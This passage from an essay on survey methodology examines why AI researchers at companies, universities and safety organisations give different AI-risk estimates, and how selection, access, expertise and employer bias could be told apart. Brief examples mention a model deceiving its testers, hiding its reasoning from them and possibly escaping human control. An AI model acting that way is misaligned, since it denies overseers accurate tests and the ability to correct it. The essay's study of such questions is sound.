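In the second row, expertise triples the safety researchers' odds and access roughly doubles them, so academics who learned the same things should raise their estimates. In the third row, selection multiplies the odds by four, donors' interests multiply them by about 3.2, and expertise halves them, perhaps because people who know the literature can rule out some popular disaster scenarios. There are infinitely many other solutions, since anyone can choose three of the numbers and solve for the fourth.

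Someone who knew all four differences still could not tell which group is closer to the truth. If selection explains the whole gap, safety organisations have attracted people who overestimate the risk if the true value is 5%, or universities have kept people who underestimate it if the true value is 25%. Both groups could also be wrong in the same direction. If a general optimism about AI had cut everyone's odds to a third of what they would otherwise be, removing it would turn 5% into 14% and 25% into 50%, and the gap in log-odds would still be 1.85.

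### Would the full list of answers help?

Different causes can produce identical distributions of answers, so even the complete distributions, which contain much more information than the medians, can't identify the cause of a gap.

Suppose half of all researchers would answer 5% and half 25%, but at one company 80 out of 100 answer 5% and only 20 answer 25%. Selection could produce this if the more worried researchers were a quarter as likely as the others to join. Or the company could have hired 50 of each, and 30 of the worried ones could then have lowered their answers to 5%, either to protect their shares or because they saw internal tests go well. The survey team would receive the same 100 answers in every case.

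Repeating the survey would give stronger evidence that the gap is real, but would not show what caused it. Adding a third employer group would not identify the cause either, because it would add only one more measured gap along with four more unknown differences.

If the questions also differ, as they did between ESPAI and the survey of the Harvard audience, the effect of the wording is another unknown in the equation.

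### The same problem in research on political beliefs

Political scientists have argued about a similar problem for decades. Thaler notes that two people who disagree at a given moment may have started with different beliefs, received news from different sources, or distorted what they learned. For AI researchers, these roughly correspond to job selection, access to information, and employer bias.

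*The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2018) examines why Republicans in the United States are much less likely than Democrats to believe that people are the main cause of climate change. A popular explanation is motivated reasoning, in which Republicans reject evidence that threatens their existing beliefs. But someone who wants only to be accurate, and who distrusts climate scientists, would discount the same evidence and reach the same opinion. Druckman and McGrath conclude that motivated reasoning is hard to detect because most of the data fit both explanations, but they don't claim that it is rare.

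A company researcher might likewise read about a model deceiving its testers and keep their estimate at 2%. They may be protecting their salary, or they may remember similar earlier reports that turned out to be exaggerated. A more careful test could persuade them in the second case but might not in the first.

Even tracking how a researcher's estimate changes may not show why it changed. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, point out that a person's beliefs before and after receiving information don't show whether that person reasoned well, unless we also know how they should have interpreted the information. A researcher whose estimate falls from 10% to 5% during a year at a company may have become biased, or may have spent the year watching safety methods work. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes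 the same difficulty with AI systems that analyse data, and concludes that telling the two apart requires looking at the intermediate steps of the analysis, which a survey that asks only for a probability doesn't record.

### Equal estimates can hide bias

A biased group can give the same estimate as another group, whether or not the other group is biased too. Suppose industry and academic researchers would both answer 5% if they had the same information and no interests at stake. Suppose also that greater access to information doubles the odds industry staff give, while employer bias halves them. The two effects would cancel, and industry staff would still answer 5%.

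| | Odds | Risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Industry staff, after access doubles the odds | 2 to 19 | 9.5% |
| Industry staff, after employer bias halves them again | 1 to 19 | 5% |

The gap is zero, although industry staff have information that academics lack and a bias that academics don't share. Without that bias, industry staff would report 9.5%, which a reader reassured by the agreement would miss.

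Two shifts would cancel exactly only by coincidence, which is a fair reason not to assume that they do. But in a survey they only have to cancel approximately, because people answer in round numbers. If the net effect raised everyone's odds by a fifth, someone who believed 5% would move to 5.9% and would probably still answer 5%.

The medians for industry and academia in ESPAI could be equal because opposing effects cancel out. Differences in access probably contribute little, because few of the industry respondents work at frontier companies, but differences in selection or expertise could still offset a bias.

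### When adjusting for more variables helps

Survey teams could also record age, earlier opinions and knowledge of AI safety, and then adjust for them by comparing people at different employers who are alike in these respects. This can bring the comparison closer to the employer's effect or further from it, depending on how each variable is related to the job and to the risk estimate. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) shows that some adjustments remove bias, while others create it.

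A confounder influences both where a person works and their risk estimate. The clearest example is what they believed about AI risk before they chose their job. If worried people prefer safety organisations and nobody changes their mind afterwards, the gap disappears among people who started with the same opinion. Adjusting for earlier opinions is therefore a good approach, but ESPAI and Field's survey did not record them.

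Previous jobs may also have shaped a researcher's earlier opinions. *Reasoning about climate change* argues that a link between political identity and belief is not positive evidence of motivated reasoning if it disappears after adjusting for prior beliefs, because accurate reasoning could produce it too. But the paper adds that identity may have shaped those prior beliefs. Similarly, if the opinions a researcher holds when joining Anthropic partly reflect five years at Google, adjusting for them would remove some of the effect of working in industry along with the effect of selection.

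A mediator is a step between cause and effect. Expertise and access gained on the job are mediators because the employer provides them and they change the estimate. Adjusting for a mediator removes part of the employer's effect. That is a mistake for anyone who wants to know the job's total effect on opinion, but it makes more sense for someone who wants to isolate employer bias. In the example where access doubles the odds and bias halves them, comparing industry staff with academics who had seen the same internal tests would show the halving, which the effect of access otherwise cancels out.

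That comparison works only if nothing else influences both access and the estimate. At a real company, people who are already worried may volunteer to run the most alarming tests. Staff with a lot of access would then have higher estimates partly because they were already worried, and adjusting for access would reintroduce selection effects into the comparison.

### How adjusting can create a gap

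A collider is a variable that two others both influence. Adjusting for one can make its causes look related when they aren't. *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* cites the example of the "obesity paradox", for which this bias has been suggested as an explanation. Among people with chronic diseases, obesity often appears to go with lower mortality, although in the population as a whole it goes with higher mortality.

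In AI surveys, having thought a lot about the risks could be a collider, meaning a variable that both worry and employer affect. Worry makes people think about the subject, and so may working with colleagues who discuss it every day. Suppose a university and a company each have 1,000 researchers, of whom 400 are worried, so there is no gap. At the university, 60% of the worried researchers and 20% of the others have thought a lot about AI risk. At the company, the figures are 80% and 60%. Comparing only the researchers who have thought a lot about AI risk would therefore produce a gap, with 67% worried at the university and 47% at the company.

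| | All researchers | Thought a lot | Thought less |
|---|---|---|---|
| University: worried | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 240 of 360 (67%) | 160 of 640 (25%) |
| Company: worried | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 320 of 680 (47%) | 80 of 320 (25%) |

In this example, the employer has no effect on worry. Yet among researchers who have thought a lot about AI risk, company researchers are 20 percentage points less likely to be worried than university researchers, which looks like strong evidence of employer bias. The gap arises because university researchers seldom think about AI risk unless it worries them, so most of those who have thought a lot about it are worried. At the company, many unworried researchers have also thought about it because the subject comes up at work.

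Among those who have thought less, there is no gap. Working at the company halves the chance of being in this group for both worried researchers (from 40% to 20%) and unworried researchers (from 80% to 40%), so the proportion who are worried stays the same. But an analyst who averaged the gaps in the two groups, weighted by group size, would still report that company researchers are about ten points less worried after adjusting for prior thought. Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024) explain in *Collider stratification bias II* that such estimates don't reflect a causal relationship in any population, including the one that produced the data.

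Answering a survey can also be a collider if both employer and worry influence who responds. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* describes this as a general problem with how people enter studies. Uneven response rates can create a false gap between industry and academia in this way even if the survey team adjusts for nothing, because the data contain only people who responded.

Adjusting for a variable can introduce bias even if the variable was measured before anyone took a job. Suppose students join an AI safety club either because they have friends in the field, who later help them find safety jobs, or because they have an anxious temperament, which later raises their risk estimates. Club membership is then a collider, meaning a variable affected by both causes, and comparing only members would create a link between employer and estimate even if the club itself had no effect on anyone.

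The amount of thought people have given to AI risk can also play different causal roles for different people. Someone who thought about it a lot as a student may have chosen their job because of it, which makes thought a confounder. A colleague may have started thinking about it at work and changed their estimate as a result, which makes thought a mediator. A survey taken at one moment records the same three facts about both: employer, amount of thought and estimate. The higher extinction estimates that Grace and colleagues found among people who had thought a lot are compatible with any of these roles. Deciding whether to adjust for thought therefore requires causal knowledge that the survey does not contain.

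### Dividing a gap into explained and unexplained parts

Labour economists have long tried to work out how much of the difference between men's and women's wages comes from discrimination. Their standard tool is the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder introduced in 1973. It divides the difference between two groups' averages into a part explained by differences in measured characteristics, such as education, and an unexplained remainder.

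Suppose safety researchers and academics take a ten-question test on AI safety. The safety researchers average eight correct answers and the academics three, and the groups' average estimates of AI risk differ by 1.85 in log-odds. An analyst fits a line relating estimates to test scores in each group. Estimates rise by 0.20 in log-odds per extra correct answer among academics and by 0.10 among safety researchers. The explained part of the gap is the five-point difference in scores multiplied by one of these slopes.

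| Slope used | Explained by test scores | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Academics' (0.20) | 5 × 0.20 = 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Safety researchers' (0.10) | 5 × 0.10 = 0.50 | 1.35 |

Knowledge explains 54% of the gap when the calculation uses the academics' slope, but only 27% when it uses the safety researchers' slope. Both calculations are valid. The first estimates how much academics' answers would rise if they scored as well as safety researchers, and the second estimates how much safety researchers' answers would fall if they scored as poorly as academics.

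The choice of reference group can even reverse the conclusion. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) compares deaths among men and women in intensive care, using 139 subsets of one dataset. With ordinary linear regression, switching the reference group changed the sign of the explained or unexplained part in 27 subsets, though only two of these reversals were statistically significant at the 5% level. A more complex machine learning model produced 76 reversals, 19 of them significant. A reversal could happen among AI researchers if studying the safety literature makes academics less worried but safety researchers more worried. The paper recommends always reporting the results for both choices of reference group.

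IZA's *Identifying and measuring economic discrimination*, a guide from a labour economics institute, warns that unmeasured differences between the groups or a badly specified model could produce the unexplained part, as bias could. People often treat it as a measure of bias when they discuss wage discrimination. In the AI example, the test measures neither access to unreleased models nor opinions held before the job. If access raised safety researchers' log-odds by 0.85, it would account for the entire unexplained part in the first row of the table, and none of it would be due to employer bias.

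Bias can also affect the explained part, so the unexplained part isn't an upper limit on bias either. Suppose a company discourages its staff from reading safety research because alarm is bad for business. Its researchers would do badly on the test, and the decomposition would attribute their low risk estimates to a lack of knowledge.

According to *Gender Differences in Wage Expectations* (2020), the two parts can be interpreted as causes only if nothing unmeasured influences more than one of the group, the measured characteristics and the outcome. In AI surveys, earlier worry about AI probably violates this condition for all three, because it can influence where people work, what they read and what they answer. Without such assumptions, the method estimates only associations, as *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) notes of wage-gap regressions.

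IZA argues that decompositions by gender or race can't have a causal interpretation, because nobody can assign people a different identity. People do change employers, however, so it makes sense to ask how a researcher's estimate would differ if they worked elsewhere, but the decomposition doesn't answer that question by itself.

### Does a gap in the convenient direction point to bias?

Someone could still object that bias becomes more likely if company researchers give far lower risk estimates than everyone else and low estimates benefit their employers.

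Bayes' rule shows when this is right:

odds of bias after seeing the gap = odds of bias before × (probability of the gap if there is bias ÷ probability of the gap if there isn't).

The gap makes employer bias more likely only to the extent that such a gap is more probable under bias than under the rival explanations. Suppose that, before seeing any answers, an observer puts the chance of substantial employer bias at 30% and thinks such bias would produce a large gap in the convenient direction 80% of the time. The table shows 100 such comparisons.

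| How often the gap appears without substantial bias | Gaps with bias | Gaps without bias | Probability of bias after seeing a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24 of 30 | 14 of 70 | 63% |
| 80% | 24 of 30 | 56 of 70 | 30% |

In the first case, seeing the gap doubles the probability of bias. This might apply if the two groups had similar backgrounds, information and reasons for choosing their jobs, so that little except bias could explain the gap. In the second case, seeing the gap does not change the probability. Safety organisations are closer to this case, because a strong tendency for worried people to join them would produce a large gap even without bias. If the gap would appear 95% of the time under the rival explanations, seeing it would lower the probability of bias slightly, to 27%.

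The objection is also weaker when an employer's interests could bias estimates in either direction, as a frontier AI company's could. If substantial bias were equally likely to lower or raise estimates, it would produce a gap in a given direction only 40% of the time. In the first row of the table, the gap would then raise the probability of bias to 46% instead of 63%. Industry toxicologists' employers have interests that favor only low estimates, so a low estimate from these toxicologists is better evidence of bias than an equally low one from AI researchers.

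A larger gap also doesn't necessarily point to bias, because another explanation may be more likely to produce a large gap. Thaler measured motivated reasoning in an online experiment with about 1,000 Americans. Participants answered a factual question with a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying whether the guess was too high or too low, from a source that was either always right or always wrong. Since they had considered both possibilities equally likely, the message gave them no reason to trust or distrust the source. Yet on political topics, they thought messages that suited their party were nine percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source.

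If the experiment's trust ratings were centred on 50%, a nine-point effect is about 0.36 in log-odds, or a fifth of the gap between risk estimates of 5% and 25%. One effect of this size could not explain that gap, but about five in the same direction could, and they might accumulate over years in a job. This comparison is only a rough guide to scale because the experiment measured trust in a message, not risk estimates.

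The job may matter as much as the employer. Little and Nunnari tested whether the order in which people received information about American ballot proposals affected their opinions, which it shouldn't if they reason well. Learning early which party tended to support a proposal made no more difference than learning it later. But when participants had to argue for or against a proposal, their assigned side influenced them more if they knew it before reading the information. Those arguing in favour were then nearly 12% more likely than those arguing against to say they would vote for the proposal, compared with about 7% if they learned their side afterwards. If the same is true of AI, bias should be stronger among executives and policy staff who defend a company's position than among researchers who work there but don't have to defend it, and most surveys of machine learning researchers would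 capture little of it.

Bayes' rule applies to the absence of a gap too. With the figures in the table's first row, seeing no gap would lower the probability of substantial bias from 30% to about 10%. This assumes the survey would detect a gap if there were one. ESPAI could have found equal medians despite a sizeable gap, so its result should lower the probability of bias by much less.

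## What a survey could add to tell the explanations apart

Survey teams can't tell what causes a gap between employers from the gap alone, but they could add questions and experiments for which the explanations predict different results. Most of these would be easy to add, but finding enough respondents at frontier companies and safety organisations is harder.

### Views before the current job

A survey could test job selection by asking people when they joined their employer and what risk estimate they would have given just before. If selection explains the whole gap, the earlier estimates should show the same gap. If safety researchers and academics had both started at about 5%, and safety researchers had moved to 25% only after joining, job selection would not explain the gap.

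That result would not explain why the safety researchers changed their minds. They may have learned more, seen internal evidence or adopted a view that suits their donors. Selection could also still affect the result, because people whose estimates fell may have left. The joining date helps separate the job's effect from general changes in opinion as AI advances. For someone who joined in 2021, the right comparison is with people who worked elsewhere over the same years.

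The main weakness of asking researchers to recall their earlier estimates is that people often remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. Suppose safety researchers' estimates rose from 5% to 25% on the job, but they remember starting at 15%, while academics' estimates stayed at 5%. Half of the current 20-point gap would then seem to come from who chose safety jobs, when all of it developed on the job.

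Asking people before they choose a job avoids this problem. CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, describes a similar study in medicine. Researchers surveyed medical students and residents about drug promotion and conflicts of interest in 2011, then followed up with another survey in 2024. They got nearly 300 responses, mostly from people who had become specialists in hospitals or clinics. The people researchers can still find after 13 years may not be typical, but an AI survey would not need to wait so long. It could start with final-year doctoral students, many of whom will have taken jobs within two years.

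### Team, seniority, equity and access

Frontier staff differ in what they know and what they stand to lose, so a single figure for all of them is a poor test of access or employer bias. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, also thinks the companies differ. TechSpot quotes him saying that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand them well.

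To test whether access to inside information explains the differences, a survey could ask respondents if they had used an unreleased model or read unpublished safety results in the past three months. It could then compare the risk estimates of those who had and those who hadn't, among coworkers at the same level on the same team. Similar estimates would be evidence against this explanation, but not conclusive, because people who never saw a failed test may have heard about it from coworkers. A difference would also be ambiguous, because worried staff may seek out the most alarming results.

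If financial interest lowers estimates, people with most of their wealth in company shares should give lower estimates than similar coworkers with little equity. However, early employees often hold the largest stakes, and they may have joined because they were worried about AI. Questioning the same people before and after they sell a large block of shares would be a better test. If their estimates did not change, that would be evidence against a direct influence of money, but loyalty to the company or years among like-minded colleagues could still bias their answers.

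Every extra detail makes respondents easier to identify. Survey teams can reduce this risk by asking for broad categories or ranges instead of exact job titles or sums, and by publishing results only for groups of at least, say, ten people.

### Anonymity and the named sponsor

In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. People who are guarded with reporters may be guarded in surveys too.

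A survey team could test whether researchers hide their views because of their employers by promising full anonymity to a random half of respondents and telling the other half that the team will know their names but keep them confidential. If they do, the two halves should give different answers, and the difference should be larger at companies than at universities. If respondents believed the promise, finding no difference would be evidence against deliberate hiding, but not against sincerely held but biased beliefs.

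The same design could test whether the sponsor's name affects answers. Critics quoted by Scientific American objected to AI Impacts' links with effective altruism. If a safety organisation and a university department jointly sponsored a survey, the team could name one to half the respondents and the other to the rest, then name both to everyone at the end. If a gap between employers appeared under only one sponsor's name, it would be partly a reaction to who was asking.

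It matters when respondents learn the sponsor's name, because a name in the invitation can change who responds. Asch and Christakis (*Different Response Rates in a Trial of Two Envelope Styles*) sent a survey to 901 doctors at a university department of medicine. They randomly used either a university envelope or one from Veterans Affairs, the US government department that runs hospitals for former soldiers. The response rate was 34% with the university envelope and 41% with the Veterans Affairs envelope. They compared response rates, so the result doesn't show whether the doctors' answers also differed.

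If an AI survey named different sponsors in its invitations, answers could differ because different people responded or because similar people answered differently. Naming the sponsor only after people open the survey mostly removes the effect on who responds. *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate* (Murdoch, Simon and colleagues, 2014) reports a randomised trial that studied both kinds of effect, examining who took part and how much sensitive information they disclosed.

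Randomised response protects respondents better than a promise of confidentiality. Each person secretly flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" came from the coin, but the survey team can still estimate the group's share. If 70% say yes to "Do you put the risk at 10% or more?", about 50 of every 100 people said yes because of the coin. The other 20 came from the 50 who answered truthfully, so the true share is about 40%. But the team needs about 3.5 times as many people to get the same precision as asking directly.

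### Giving everyone the same evidence

A survey team could also ask all groups to judge the same hypothetical case. For example, if a model hid its reasoning from testers in three of 100 tests, and in none after retraining, how likely would its successor be to escape human control?

If company researchers and academics judged such cases alike but still gave different overall risk estimates, that would weaken the idea that they interpret evidence differently, whether through expertise or bias. If they disagreed about the cases, expertise and bias would both remain possible explanations. Unequal access to information would be a less likely one because everyone had the same facts, although insiders might fill in missing details from what they had seen at work.

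A survey could look for bias by randomly attributing the same results to the respondent's own employer or to a rival. If employees found the results more reassuring when they were attributed to their own company, they might be biased, or they might have good reasons to trust their colleagues' work. Ratings from outsiders would help to show which.

Medical researchers have run similar experiments with labels. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, 395 Dutch psychiatrists rated a summary of an invented drug trial. Some versions disclosed industry funding, and some reported that the drug had worked. Disclosing the funding changed the trial's perceived credibility by only 0.12 points on a ten-point scale, and the 95% interval rules out an effect of more than about half a point. The psychiatrists found a negative result 0.81 points more credible than a positive one, so the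 experiment could detect a moderate effect. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, likewise found no evidence that disclosures greatly affected French general practitioners' confidence in a trial's conclusions.

These experiments show that busy professionals will rate invented cases. They are weak evidence about employer bias, because they tested whether doctors distrust other people's funding, not whether doctors favour those who pay them.

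### Two experiments on AI risk

Field's experiment with four randomly assigned readings came closest to giving AI researchers from different employers the same evidence, but their opinions changed so little that the change could have been due to chance. Respondents found the passage by Stuart Russell the most convincing. One respondent objected that their assigned reading had "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

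Field suggests that people resisted changing their minds because they hold firm, coherent worldviews, but the experiment was too small to establish this. About 22 people per reading completed the experiment. With answers as varied as those Field collected, two groups of that size would have to differ by about a full point on the five-point scale for the experiment to detect the difference reliably. Comparing how much each person's answers changed would detect smaller differences, but it wouldn't help compare employers, because dividing seven safety researchers among four readings leaves only one or two for each.

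The study of the Harvard event, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, did collect risk estimates. The event lasted about an hour. Nate Soares of the safety organisation MIRI argued that superhuman AI threatens human extinction, and a discussion with counterarguments and audience questions followed. Of roughly 180 people in the audience, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. The median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and people who knew less about the subject changed more.

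| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 points |

We would expect this if newcomers heard arguments that the others already knew. But newcomers had not started with lower estimates than the others, so unfamiliarity with the arguments had not made them less worried. That may be true only of this audience, because people who know little about AI risk rarely attend a talk on extinction unless it already worries them.

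No comparison group heard a different talk, so the study can't separate the effect of the arguments from social pressure to agree with the speaker. Soares also co-wrote the study, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted. The 25 people affiliated with universities did not differ significantly from the other 64, but those 64 included retired people and many who worked outside science, so this result doesn't compare academia with the AI industry.

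A better experiment would randomly assign researchers from each type of employer to read either the strongest arguments on both sides or something irrelevant, then collect their risk estimates immediately and again months later. If the gap between employers came from one group not knowing the arguments, it should shrink among those who read them. If it didn't shrink, that would count against this form of the expertise explanation, but not against one based on expertise that takes years to acquire.

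A survey could also have researchers exchange their reasons anonymously and then revise their ratings, as participants did in the Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. If the gap between employers then narrowed, it might have come from missing information, or people might have just moved towards the average. To tell these apart, the survey could show a random half of the researchers the other group's ratings without the reasons. The Delphi study had too few frontier staff for such a comparison.

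### Following up people who didn't answer

A survey team can test for participation bias by choosing some non-respondents at random and trying much harder to reach them. ESPAI's organisers compared respondents with non-respondents using public information, which could not reveal the non-respondents' opinions.

Suppose a team invites 1,000 frontier researchers and 100 answer, of whom 38 put the risk at 10% or more. The team knows nothing about the other 900, so the true share could be anywhere from 4% to 94%. The team then picks 100 of the 900 at random, contacts them personally and asks only one question. Sixty answer, and 12 of them put the risk at 10% or more.

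Each of these 100 people represents nine non-respondents, so the 60 who answered represent 540 people, of whom 108 are concerned. Adding the original 38 gives 146 concerned people, with the views of 360 still unknown. Apart from random error, the true share must now be between 15% and 51%. If those 360 resemble the 60 who answered the follow-up, the share is about 22%, far below the original 38%.

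A survey could include a follow-up with people who didn't respond at first, so that researchers can compare their answers with the original ones. Similar answers would be evidence against participation bias, although people who never answered could still differ. Researchers should make this comparison separately for each employer group, because the bias may be stronger in some groups than in others.

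An easier check is to compare early and late answers. Grace and colleagues sent at least four reminders in 2023. If people who answered only after the last reminder were less worried than those who answered earlier, people who never answered might be less worried still.

### How many people are enough?

Detecting a small gap takes far more frontier researchers than any survey has reached. The usual standard is a 5% significance level, meaning that a survey reports a difference in only 5% of cases where none exists, and 80% power, meaning that it detects a real difference four times out of five. If the true shares answering 10% or more are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each group is

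*n* = 7.85 × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

| Shares answering 10% or more | Gap | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 38% and 43% | 5 points | about 1,500 |
| 38% and 48% | 10 points | about 380 |
| 38% and 58% | 20 points | about 95 |
| 38% and 68% | 30 points | about 40 |

If 10% of frontier researchers responded, as in ESPAI's industry group, a survey would need 15,000 invitations to get 1,500 answers. LinkedIn shows about 26,000 employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind combined, but many of them are not researchers. The copied list of people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* has too few entries, at 1,134, and its signers are not a random sample of opinion.

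Existing samples are much smaller. The next table shows the smallest gap each sample could reliably detect if everyone in it and a very large comparison group answered the same question.

| Existing group | People | Smallest reliably detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers in Field's survey | 7 | about 52 points |
| Frontier staff in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | 20 | about 31 points |
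| Safety leaders at the 2026 summit | 59 | about 18 points |

For safety organisations, how organisers chose respondents is a bigger problem than how many they surveyed. The share answering 10% or more was at least 34 percentage points higher at the summit than on ESPAI's hundred-year question, and about 30 people per group would be enough to detect a gap that large. Thirty safety researchers drawn at random from a complete list would therefore be more informative than several hundred recruited through one fellowship or event.

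Experiments within employer groups need more people. To detect that anonymity changes answers by 10 percentage points more at companies than at universities, a survey would need roughly 1,500 people from each type of employer, about 760 with anonymity and 760 without.

Following the same people over time takes far fewer respondents, because it removes most of the variation between individuals. Answers to ESPAI's general extinction question had a standard deviation of 23 points, so detecting a five-point difference between two groups' means would take about 330 people in each. If people's answers a year apart had a correlation of 0.8, about 130 people per group would be enough to detect that one group's mean had changed by five points more than the other's. A panel of 130 frontier researchers and 130 academics is realistic, but a survey of 1,500 frontier researchers probably isn't.

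### Reporting a split by employer

Survey teams could make their existing data much more useful by publishing the following for every employer group:

- the number of people who answered each question, and how the team assigned them to groups
- the share who answered at or above fixed thresholds, such as 10% and 50%, as well as the median
- a 95% interval for each figure and for the gap itself
- the exact wording of the question, including its conditions and answer format
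- the number of people invited and the response rate.

A survey could report each group's response rate and estimates, with their uncertainty, in two sentences. With invented numbers, an entry for one group might read: "We invited 1,200 researchers at frontier companies and 130 (11%) answered. Their median estimate was 5% (95% interval 4% to 10%), and 40% of them (32% to 48%) gave an estimate of 10% or more."
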